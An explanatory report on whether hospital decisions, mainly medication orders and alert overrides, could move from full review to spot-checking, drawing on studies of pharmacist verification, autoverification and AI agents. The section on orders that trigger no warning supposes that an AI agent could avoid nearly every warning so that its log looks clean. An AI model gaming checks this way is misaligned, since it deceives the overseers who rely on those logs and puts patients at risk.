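# Which hospital decisions could safely move from full review to spot-checking

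## What full review and spot-checking mean in a hospital

In a hospital, review means that a qualified person checks a decision made by someone else or by a computer program, and can change it. Pharmacists review doctors' drug orders, and nurses review the messages that patients send to a clinic. **Full review** means checking every decision, normally before it takes effect. **Spot-checking** means checking only a chosen fraction and letting the rest take effect unchecked. Hospitals already do both, sometimes for the same kind of decision at different hours of the day.

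Software prepares more of these decisions than it used to, and in some hospitals it has begun to carry them out. Each decision a person must check takes staff time. Drug orders are a good example of what this checking achieves, because several people and machines check each order in turn.

### One drug order, from prescriber to patient

On a ward of a large US hospital, an antibiotic order for a patient with an infection and weak kidneys would follow the route described in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023). A nurse or a member of the pharmacy staff first uses two sources to list the medicines the patient takes at home. The doctor then enters the order on a computer form that offers the common doses and frequencies. Clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations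 about a particular patient, compares the order with the patient's record. It may warn of an allergy, a duplicate, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors often override these warnings, which means they dismiss them and go ahead with the order.

Next, in a step called verification, a pharmacist checks the order's dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A pharmacist who disagrees with the order cannot change it alone. In the Canadian hospitals that *Quality improvement for parenteral nutrition in hospital* examined, a pharmacist with a question about an intravenous feeding order must find the prescriber in person or send a secure message, and the prescriber must approve any change before the pharmacy mixes the bag.

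Most large US hospitals keep common drugs on the ward in a computer-controlled cabinet. A nurse can take a dose of a routine medicine from the cabinet only after a pharmacist has verified the order. Antidotes and drugs for inserting a breathing tube are exceptions because a patient may need them within minutes. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site for the public, lists this "rights" checklist among the ordinary safeguards of a hospital stay.

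The scan only confirms that the dose in the nurse's hand matches the order. If the doctor ordered ten times too much and the pharmacist missed it, the barcodes will still match. Shermock and colleagues call verification a crucial defence for this reason. Once the pharmacist has approved a bad order, little except the nurse's own knowledge is likely to stop it.

Inspectors of US hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly all medication orders in advance, with exceptions for emergencies, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has a standard on the subject. But according to *Optimization of inpatient medication administration among persons with Parkinson’s disease*, only 43% of hospitals have pharmacists reviewing orders in real time around the clock. Another 7.5% cannot review orders in advance once the pharmacy has closed, so pharmacists look at the night's orders when it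 reopens. In those hospitals, an order that would get full review in the afternoon gets **retrospective review** at night, which is a check on a decision that has already taken effect.

Shermock and colleagues describe how pharmacists at Helsinki University Hospital in Finland checked only certain orders, such as those for high-alert medicines (drugs that do grave harm when used incorrectly), and only in some units and on weekdays. Nurses could give a medicine before a pharmacist had seen the order. While the hospital was preparing a new record system, installed between 2018 and 2021, there was talk of its warnings replacing pharmacists' reviews. Instead, ordering errors increased. Some of the increase came from errors that staff had previously under-reported, but the wards were also short of experienced nurses who could spot a bad order. Doctors and nurses asked for pharmacists to check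 orders at weekends too.

This is weak evidence that more checking protects patients, because the review doesn't count the people harmed and one of its three authors works for the hospital's pharmacy. It does suggest that the checks depend on one another. A hospital may manage for years with few pharmacist checks because its nurses are good, and realize this only when the nurses leave.

### Five ways to check, and what each can stop

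When a hospital designs a check, it chooses which decisions a person reviews and, separately, whether the person reviews them before or after they take effect. In practice, these choices combine into five arrangements.

| Way of checking | What a person sees | What it can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every case, before release | Stop it, if the reviewer notices |
| Retrospective review of all cases | Every case, after release | Limit the harm, or only discover it |
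| Random sample | A fraction drawn by chance | Show how common errors are; stop few |
| Risk-weighted sample | Mostly the cases likeliest to be wrong or to do harm | Catch more of the serious errors, if the ranking is good |
| Escalated cases only | Cases the system hands over | Stop errors the system suspects, and no others |

Sampling and escalation are both forms of spot-checking, since most decisions can take effect without anyone reviewing them. A hospital can draw a sample before or after release, but only a check before release can keep an error from reaching the patient.

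How useful a late check is depends on the decision. A pharmacist who reads last night's orders at 7 a.m. can still correct most of a ten-day course of antibiotics ordered at the wrong dose, but can do nothing about a single large injection that a nurse gave at 2 a.m. Reviewing the injection afterward only helps the hospital learn from it.

Checking a small random sample of orders prevents few errors, but it is a good way to measure how common they are. Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 orders in a month and 100 of them contain a real error. A reviewer who checks a random 5% will see, on average, five of the bad orders, and the other 95 will go through. But because every order is equally likely to be checked, the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all orders.

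Risk-weighting trades some of that fairness for protection. The hospital directs its reviewers to the drugs, patients or outputs that worry it most, as Helsinki did with high-alert medicines. Software can also choose what they review. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of work in which one language model grades another's output, suggests that for lower-risk material such as clinical notes and summaries, the grading model could pick out suspect items for a clinician to read. The review also warns that if the grading model wrongly passes an unsafe item, no person may ever read it. A hospital that relies on this kind of ranking therefore needs to check a small random sample of the cases ranked safe to detect when the ranking fails.

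**Escalation** means that the system itself passes a case to a person, either because the case meets a set rule or because the system is uncertain. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* evaluated a rule-based system at a Chinese hospital. Software compares each prescription with rules drawn from package inserts, guidelines and past prescriptions. Prescriptions that comply go straight to pricing and dispensing, and the rest are assigned a "reminder", "warning" or "mandatory" level. At the reminder level, escalation is only a notice, and the doctor may issue the prescription unchanged. At the warning level, the doctor must revise the prescription or record a reason for disagreeing. A prescription that complies with every rule but is wrong for the particular patient is never escalated.

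Escalation by uncertainty has a similar weakness because it misses cases in which the AI is consistently wrong. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested an AI system on past hospital cases and measured how consistently it reached the same diagnosis. When the system kept only cases with a consistency of at least 0.90, it kept 49.4% of them and was right in 98.9% of those. That is a good result for a filter, but out of 1,000 cases, the system would pass 506 to a person and keep 494, of which it would get about five wrong.

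### What an AI agent adds

Hospitals have long used fixed rules, such as showing a warning whenever a dose exceeds the limit. Many also use prediction scores, such as an estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff decide what to do about each score.

An **AI agent** carries out a task in several steps and can act in other systems, such as the patient record. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review, defines agents by their ability to perceive their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal someone has set. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, distinguish them from rule-based automation, which applies fixed logic to structured inputs. Agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can work from free text and handle situations that no rule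 covers. But this also means nobody can tell in advance what an agent will do, the way a pharmacist can tell what a dose limit will do.

Agents also change what a reviewer has to check. A score is a single output that a person can accept or reject. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* points out that an agent may start a chain of actions that lasts hours or days and change course along the way. Chu and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a skin biopsy result, matches it to the patient and the spot on the body, alerts the dermatologist and contacts a surgeon. Someone who checked only the surgical booking could find nothing wrong with it even if the agent had matched the result to the wrong patient.

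The point at which a person checks a chain of steps therefore matters as much as how many chains they check. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of the field, distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve from placing the orders. It recommends human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence steps, rather than a "nominal final review" at the end. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise recommends that hospitals specify, for each task, which actions an agent may take alone and which need a clinician's confirmation.

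So far, US hospitals have used AI agents mostly for phone calls. WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, runs a voice agent named Ana, which it developed with Hippocratic AI. Ana first called patients about bowel cancer screening and colonoscopy preparation. Clinicians monitored the initial calls, and only two of the first hundred or so patients had to be connected to a person, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why a health system is launching a generative AI 'agent'*. By July 2026, Ana was handling more than 160,000 calls a month and over 7,000 hours of conversation, according to WellSpan Health's *WellSpan expands Hippocratic AI partnership to enhance operations and patient experience* (2026). Ana now answers incoming calls and books primary care appointments.

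If those hours are monthly too, listening to every call would occupy more than 40 people full time, so full review would remove the reason for having this agent. WellSpan, which is an investor in Hippocratic AI, gives no figures in its announcement for errors or for the share of calls that staff check today. The two handovers in the first hundred patients are not an error rate, because an agent that fails to recognise trouble also hands over very few calls.

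Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is using AI for work closer to clinical judgment, putting a voice agent on its nurse triage line, where nurses sort callers by how urgently they need help. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that the agent would go to all eight of the institute's sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures relief for the nurses, but safety depends on whether the agent sent them the right calls, which the figure doesn't measure.

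Much of the AI in hospitals still only reads and writes text. At Duke's health system, a tool named Scout searches patient records, summarises them and drafts text. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Scout answers staff requests with citations to the record, so a person can check the answer before acting. But some AI tools are starting to act as well. In October 2026 the records company Epic enabled its agents to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

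Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, is moving more slowly. ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) describes a 15-month programme in which agents will run alongside the existing manual work, starting with matching suppliers' statements to invoices. In **shadow mode**, a system runs on live cases but its decisions don't take effect, so a hospital can compare them with its staff's decisions before relying on them.

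### What spot-checking competes with

Spot-checking should be compared with review by real people, since it would always lose to a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers have a **catch rate**, the share of real errors that they find and correct, and it is below 100%. One reason is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which has appeared in experiments with errors planted in AI-drafted messages. Good software may make this bias worse, because a pharmacist who has approved 300 correct orders in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

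In the earlier example of 10,000 orders with 100 errors, suppose that pharmacists catch 60 of the errors when they review every order. Suppose the hospital instead has them check only the riskiest 2,000 orders, which contain 70 of the errors, and that having more time for each order lets them catch 85% of those. They still stop about 60 errors, with a fifth of the reviews. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the catch rate stays at 60%, the smaller check stops only 42 errors. If the hospital picks the 2,000 orders at random, it stops about 17 even at the 85% rate. The case for spot-checking therefore depends on how well the hospital can tell risky cases from safe ones, and on whether its reviewers catch a larger share of errors when they have fewer cases to review. Hospitals can measure both but seldom know either. They can't get the catch rate from a log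 of corrections, because the log leaves out the errors that reviewers missed.

Full review also takes staff time. Duke's endocrinology division receives hundreds of patient messages each week, many of them administrative. The division set up a team of nurses to intercept all of them, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation found that this spared the doctors but moved a substantial workload onto the nurses. Nurses who are forwarding parking questions have less time for patients who are ill. Judging whether a decision could move to spot-checking therefore means comparing the errors that staff miss under the current review, including when they are tired or working at night, with the errors that a smaller check would miss. The comparison also includes how serious those errors are and what staff would do with the time saved.

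## Medication warnings that clinicians override

Ordering software can record each time a doctor dismisses a warning about a drug order. Doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see, and in some hospitals nearly all of them. This high override rate does not show that the warnings are worthless and should be removed, or that doctors have stopped checking and a machine may as well decide, although other evidence gives some support to both conclusions.

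### How a warning interrupts an order

An interruptive warning requires a response before the clinician can continue, while a passive one only appears on the screen. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, an allergy warning halts the order. The doctor then either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) explains that the software warns about the drug in the patient's allergy record and chemically related drugs.

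Some hospitals make the most serious warnings harder to override. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a group of doctors and pharmacists sorted drug interactions by severity. A doctor must type a reason and confirm it with a password to override a "very severe" warning (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). Doctors can override the pop-up for a "severe" interaction without giving a reason, and the remaining interactions appear only in an information bar.

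Researchers usually measure overrides by counting the orders that doctors place unchanged after a warning. This can miss some overrides, because some doctors cancel the order and then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* therefore also counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

Counting overrides can also make doctors look more dismissive than they are. Some drugs lengthen the heart's QT interval, a part of its electrical cycle, and this can set off a dangerous rhythm. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, doctors changed the drugs of only 3 of 154 patients after a warning. But on the geriatric ward, staff ran a heart tracing or changed the treatment within a day in 60.2% of cases and within a week in 91.9%. Some of those tracings would have happened anyway. Still, all three drug changes followed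 tracings that showed a real problem, and a count of overrides would miss that benefit.

### How reviewers judge an override

To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers write criteria for each type of warning, and pharmacists or doctors apply them to the patient's record. For example, overriding an allergy warning may be appropriate if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found close agreement between reviewers. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

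Two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong or too generous. Many studies treat "will monitor" as a good reason to override, and it is among the reasons doctors give most often. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* points out that doctors who give such reasons are promising a later action, which usually takes a separate step. A reviewer who relies on the stated reason may approve an override even though nobody ordered the blood test needed for monitoring.

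### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025, preprint) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies assessed clinical outcomes.

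The type of warning explains part of this spread. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate across all types of warning, but 98% for duplicate drugs and 2.2% for warnings that suggested a substitute drug because of the patient's kidneys.

Wong, Amato and colleagues found similar differences in intensive care. Their paper, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, used a random sample from 47,449 overrides made between 2009 and 2011. They later repeated the study at the same hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in each study. "Geriatric" warnings concern drugs that are risky for older people, and "renal" warnings concern drugs or doses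 unsuitable for people with weak kidneys.

| Type of warning | Boston intensive care, 2009–2011 | Boston intensive care, 2016–2017 | 793-bed teaching hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 94% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| Interaction | 84% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Geriatric | 57% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Renal | 27% | 87.5% | 2.2% |

In the earlier Boston study, allergy warnings look like good candidates for silencing, while doctors seem to override renal warnings too often. But a few years later, in the same hospital, doctors were right to override most renal warnings. Between the two studies, the hospital had switched from its own record system, with carefully tailored renal warnings, to a commercial one. Half of the renal overrides in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those warnings clinically insignificant. A hospital therefore can't rely on published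 percentages to decide which warnings to silence. It has to audit its own warnings and repeat the audit whenever the software changes.

The geriatric figure for 2016–2017 is based on only 21 overrides. Clinicians overrode 2.3% of geriatric warnings, so those few overrides were mostly mistakes.

### From an override to an injury

The later Boston study also tracked patients' outcomes. Between July 2016 and April 2017, the software in six intensive care units issued 24,231 warnings of five types, and clinicians overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers examined 2,448 overrides from 712 hospital stays, choosing types of warning that were frequent or could prevent serious harm. Two pharmacists independently judged each override, and together they found 81.6% appropriate.

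Other reviewers, who didn't know which overrides had been judged appropriate, looked for **adverse drug events**. These are injuries caused by a medicine, whether or not anyone made an error. They found 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate. Those patients also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

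These rates can't be applied to all 2,448 overrides, because the researchers could look for injuries only where the patient had received the drug, which happened after 1,636 of them. They found 56 events in total, which fits the rates only if about 80 of those 1,636 overrides were inappropriate. In that case, inappropriate overrides made up about 5% of those that reached a patient and led to about 13 of the 56 events, or roughly a quarter. Applying the rates to all 2,448 overrides would give about 74 events from the 450 inappropriate ones and about 55 from the 1,998 appropriate ones, so about 18% of the overrides would appear to account for about 58% of the events.

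Preventing every inappropriate override would have avoided at most a quarter of the events, even though an inappropriate override is far more dangerous than an appropriate one. The rest followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved. The calculation also implies that most of the drugs ordered inappropriately never reached the patient. Perhaps a pharmacist or nurse stopped some of them, in which case the doctor's override was safer than it looked because someone else was still checking.

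Of the 56 events, 52 were "potential", meaning that the injury could have had another cause, as when the illness itself brings on delirium. The most common of these was a QT interval above 500 milliseconds, a worrying reading on a heart tracing that a patient would not necessarily feel. Of the four definite events, three followed warnings that exactly matched a recorded allergy. One patient, whose QT interval was already long on admission, died a few days after their heart stopped. A clinician had overridden a warning about combining the sedating antidepressant trazodone with ritonavir, an antiviral, and the reviewers considered it possible that the combination had contributed.

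In the earlier study, Wong and colleagues found seven actual adverse drug events among 366 sampled overrides in which the patient received the drug. The risk was again higher when the override was inappropriate. Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that heeding the warnings would have prevented the injuries.

### What to silence and what to audit

In 2023, software at the Alabama hospital issued 101,492 allergy warnings, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the warnings concerned the exact drug in the allergy record. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially turn off 52% to 70% of these warnings safely. They presumed that those patients had tolerated the drug, so a hospital should first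 check a sample of the records for reactions.

The Leuven figures show the risk of silencing warnings just because doctors override them. Half of the 38,409 very severe warnings there concerned patients with orders for two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding when combined. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these warnings, usually because they were switching the patient from one drug to the other. The software warned about any two interacting orders within seven days of each other, even if the patient never took both drugs at once.

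As a safeguard, pharmacists at Leuven retrospectively review overrides of very severe warnings. Among 8,159 overrides of the anticoagulant warning, they found 88 in which the patient was actually on both drugs, and the doctors accepted their advice every time. If the warning had been silenced, the pharmacists would have had no list of overrides to review. Instead of silencing it, Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend setting the time window separately for each interaction, which should remove many of the false warnings.

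The pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and made a recommendation in 453 cases, or 3.2%. But of the 23 drug pairs that triggered the most warnings, eight each led to a recommendation in more than 8% of reviews. Those eight pairs accounted for 9% of all the reviews and a third of the recommendations. A hospital short of pharmacists could review every override for such pairs and only a sample of the rest.

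But the anticoagulant pairs aren't among those eight, because only 1.1% of their overrides were wrong. A random 10% sample of those overrides would have found about nine of the 88 patients. A hospital that only counts recommendations per review treats a bleeding risk as equal to any other problem, so it would also have to weigh how bad the harm could be. For these pairs, it could do better than random sampling by having the software identify patients who are actually receiving both drugs and refer all of them to a pharmacist.

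Audits can focus on prescribers as well as on drugs. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 prescribers, fewer than 7% of those who triggered a renal warning, accounted for almost half of the warnings and overrode 90.5% of them. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of renal overrides appropriate. But doctors who overrode less often did only slightly better, so auditing only the heaviest overriders would have missed many bad decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates and found 68.2% appropriate. That result is useful for feedback to those clinicians, but it isn't an estimate for all primary care clinicians because the sample left out those who overrode less often.

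Doctors' views on which warnings to silence are an imperfect guide. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* that several of the reasons for suppressing warnings were questionable on safety grounds. Hospitals, however, tend to keep too many warnings on. Melissa Baysari, who studies digital health at the University of Sydney, told Australian Pharmacist (*Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*) that her team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave interaction warnings off for a study. In her view, adding more warnings shifts the blame for an incident from the organisation to the clinician.

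### Whether the warnings are useless

A warning that doctors override nine times in ten could still be worth having if it prevents a serious injury the tenth time. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors see the warning with patients whose doctors don't. These comparisons are much less common than counts of overrides, and the results for drug-interaction warnings are poor.

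*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce harm from the interactions they targeted. The odds ratio for harm was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are compatible with either a large reduction in harm or some increase.

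Baysari, Li and colleagues studied five Australian hospitals before and after they installed electronic records, two with interaction warnings and three without. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, they report that only 200 of 37,229 potential interactions led to harm, and that the warnings made no significant difference to patient harm or to the number of clinically relevant interactions.

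The results are better for warnings in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of warning and found better prescribing in 58 of them. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Most of the studies were of low quality, and more than half only compared prescribing before and after a change. A low override rate can also be a bad sign. In one trial described in the review, a warning that was almost impossible to override was meant to stop doctors from combining the anticoagulant warfarin with a particular antibiotic, but it delayed antibiotics that patients needed and led some doctors to stop warfarin by accident.

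The most useful evidence for hospitals is a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where the software warned only about drug interactions that were high-risk in that setting. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reported that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reported that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and that staff monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable. Standard interaction warnings therefore probably do little for patients, but a short list chosen for the ward can help.

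### Whether doctors are still checking

The usual explanation for high override rates is **alert fatigue**, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. Some direct evidence supports this. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, over half of the doctors surveyed admitted that they sometimes delete warnings without reading them thoroughly. Doctors in Alabama told researchers informally that they often expect a false warning and choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option.

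Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition, which used the number of warnings as a stand-in. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. To use this measure, a hospital would have to start auditing responses before it suspected a problem.

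Tired clinicians who dismiss everything should override every type of warning at similar rates. At the Boston hospital, clinicians overrode 97.1% of renal warnings but only 2.3% of geriatric ones, so they were clearly telling them apart. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.5% of allergy warnings when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. That looks much more like habit, although most of those patients had taken the drug before.

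A doctor can also have a high rate of appropriate overrides while missing most of the correct warnings. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 warnings, of which 200 are correct. The first dismisses 900 without reading them, including 180 of the correct ones. The second reads them all and overrides the 800 incorrect warnings, but also mistakenly overrides 100 of the correct ones. Both override 90% of their warnings. Reviewers would judge 80% of the first doctor's overrides appropriate and 89% of the second's, a seemingly small difference, but the first doctor acted on only 20 of the 200 correct warnings, while the second acted on 100.

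To learn how often doctors act on correct warnings, reviewers must judge the warnings doctors accepted as well as those they overrode. Most studies look only at overrides, but *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* took random samples of both. A hospital could do the same with a few hundred cases.

There is also evidence that many overrides are deliberate. *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* describes a system in which doctors had to speak to a pharmacist to get an override password. They heard a detailed explanation of the danger and still overrode the warnings at a high rate. They may have been wrong, but they almost certainly noticed the warnings.

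### Orders that trigger no warning

An override log contains only orders that the software flagged. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug for the diagnosis, or forgets one the patient needs, the software may not give a warning, and the log would then have no record of the error. Only seven of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported what share of real problems the warning systems caught or missed.

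This gap matters more when an AI agent writes the orders. An agent with access to the same drug database could avoid nearly every warning, so its log would show far fewer warnings than a doctor's. But avoiding warnings doesn't necessarily make prescribing safer. *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,144 patients on opioids in five Australian hospitals. Interaction warnings cut the odds of a potential opioid interaction by 45%, but made no significant difference to the interactions that pharmacists considered clinically relevant.

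If a hospital let an agent's orders through whenever they triggered no warning, it would be relying on the same rules that failed to separate important interactions from trivial ones. To learn how often such orders are wrong, pharmacists would have to check a random sample against the full patient record, looking for drugs that should have been ordered as well as drugs that shouldn't have been.

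## Medication orders released without a pharmacist's review

About half of all medication errors begin with the order, according to AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US federal evidence review. Most errors do no harm. An estimated 1.7% of prescriptions from US pharmacies contain an error, but only about 0.1% contain a clinically significant one. The rates are probably higher in hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and take more drugs. Adverse drug events make up 39% of adverse events among hospital patients, and about 27% of these drug events are preventable. Checking orders can do little to prevent the rest, such as a reaction caused by an unknown allergy.

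Electronic ordering with warnings prevents some errors that occur with paper orders. In an early study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026). But the early successes came from software that hospitals had built themselves. AHRQ points out that most hospitals now use vendors' products, which fit local needs less closely.

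An overview of seven systematic reviews found that medication errors fell by 54% to 92% and adverse drug events by 35% to 53%. Most of the underlying studies only compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. The one meta-analysis limited to stronger designs gave an odds ratio of 0.74 for errors compared with paper (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.79). AHRQ reports this as moderate-certainty evidence, which seems generous for two small studies whose results are compatible with either fewer or more errors.

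### What ordering software misses

The Leapfrog Group, which rates US hospitals on safety, tests each year how well their ordering software catches dangerous orders. A prescriber enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's live system, orders drugs for them and records any warnings. The group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) includes the example of a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug. The hospital's score is the share of unsafe orders that produce a correct warning.

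The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard for electronic ordering rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025 (Leapfrog Group, 2026). But a hospital can meet the standard with software that warns about only 60% of the test errors. Recent scores average about 75%, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026), so about a quarter of the unsafe test orders get no correct warning.

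Much of the shortfall comes from hospitals' own settings. When Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings, with every warning switched on, it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019 averaged between 61% and 69%, depending on the year. In 2018, their software warned about 78% of the dangerous interactions but only 36% of the drugs that were wrong for the patient's diagnosis, and it missed nearly a fifth of the orders that could have killed the patient. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, so they have an interest in blaming the settings. But hospitals with the same product scored anywhere from 24% to 100% in 2018, a range the product alone can't explain.

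Doctors already override so many warnings that few hospitals would want all of them switched on. But if a hospital also uses warnings to decide which orders need a pharmacist's review, silencing a warning not only hides it from doctors but also stops it from holding orders for that review.

### How autoverification works

**Autoverification** means that software releases an order by rule, without a person's review. Babcock and Nelson, in *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, describe the rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The hospital has an "always" list and a "no" list.

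The "always" list covers:

- contrast agents and radioactive drugs for scans
- dialysis orders that repeat an unchanged treatment plan
- breast milk and formula
- stock medicines in selected areas, such as the emergency department and the recovery room
- any other medicine whose record in the system says "Always Autoverify"

Under the "no" list, which applies in the adult and psychiatric hospitals, an order goes to a pharmacist if it triggers a warning of high or very high importance, if the medicine's record forbids autoverification or requires dual verification, or if the medicine is in a blocked group such as systemic antibiotics.

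Suppose a doctor in the emergency department orders ondansetron, a drug for nausea, from the department's stock. The order qualifies for release without a pharmacist's review because the doctor placed it in the emergency department. If it triggers no serious warning and nothing in the drug's record blocks it, the software verifies it, and a nurse can take the dose from the cabinet at once. If the patient's record lists an allergy to ondansetron, the order triggers a serious warning and goes to a pharmacist instead.

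In September 2021, 401 warnings stopped autoverification at Vanderbilt, and 187 of them concerned allergies. If these were like the allergy warnings in Alabama, most of which concerned drugs the patient had already taken, pharmacists had to review many harmless orders. That wastes time but is fairly safe. The greater danger is that an unsafe order triggers no warning and is released without review.

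Babcock and Nelson found no case in which someone retracted an autoverified order and entered it again, a pattern that often means the first order was for the wrong patient. This is a narrow test of safety because it detects only mistakes that someone noticed and corrected. They also estimated that autoverification saved 31 to 37 minutes that month across only 16 doses of six drugs, by adding up how long similar orders usually waited for verification. This total measures how much sooner patients could get their medicines, and the saving in pharmacists' work was probably smaller.

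### How many hospitals use it

The share of US hospitals that reported using an autoverification tool rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% by 2023, according to American Society of Health-System Pharmacists figures cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*.

These percentages are shares of hospitals, not of orders. A hospital that autoverifies only contrast agents counts the same as one that releases most of its painkiller orders without review. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals could have the tool switched on while pharmacists still read almost every order on the wards. Measuring how far a hospital has moved from full review would require the share of orders it releases without review, broken down by drug and ward.

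### The Mayo Clinic's test in shadow mode

The best evidence on wider autoverification comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues tested whether rules could pick out routine orders that don't need a pharmacist's review. The rules ran in shadow mode, so every order still went to a pharmacist.

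Six pharmacists started from the 20 drugs that Mayo's pharmacists verified most often and chose ten. These included acetaminophen (paracetamol), several laxatives, the opioid antidote naloxone and the stomach-acid drug pantoprazole. The pharmacists added some riskier drugs, such as potassium chloride, to test the system's limits. For each drug, they wrote rules on dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions. Other specialists then reviewed the rules.

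The pharmacy's software team attached the rules to hidden warnings. When an order reached a pharmacist, the software recorded whether the order passed, and the pharmacist decided as usual without knowing the result. The researchers could then compare the software's result with the pharmacist's decision on the same order, under the same conditions. Because the checks were hidden, they could also be stricter than the warnings doctors see without adding to alert fatigue.

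Over five days in April 2022, the system evaluated 13,404 orders for adults. Pharmacists approved 13,133. The other 271 counted as rejected because a pharmacist refused or changed the order, or because someone cancelled it after a pharmacist opened it. The rules passed 7,493 orders, including 105 of the 271 rejected orders.

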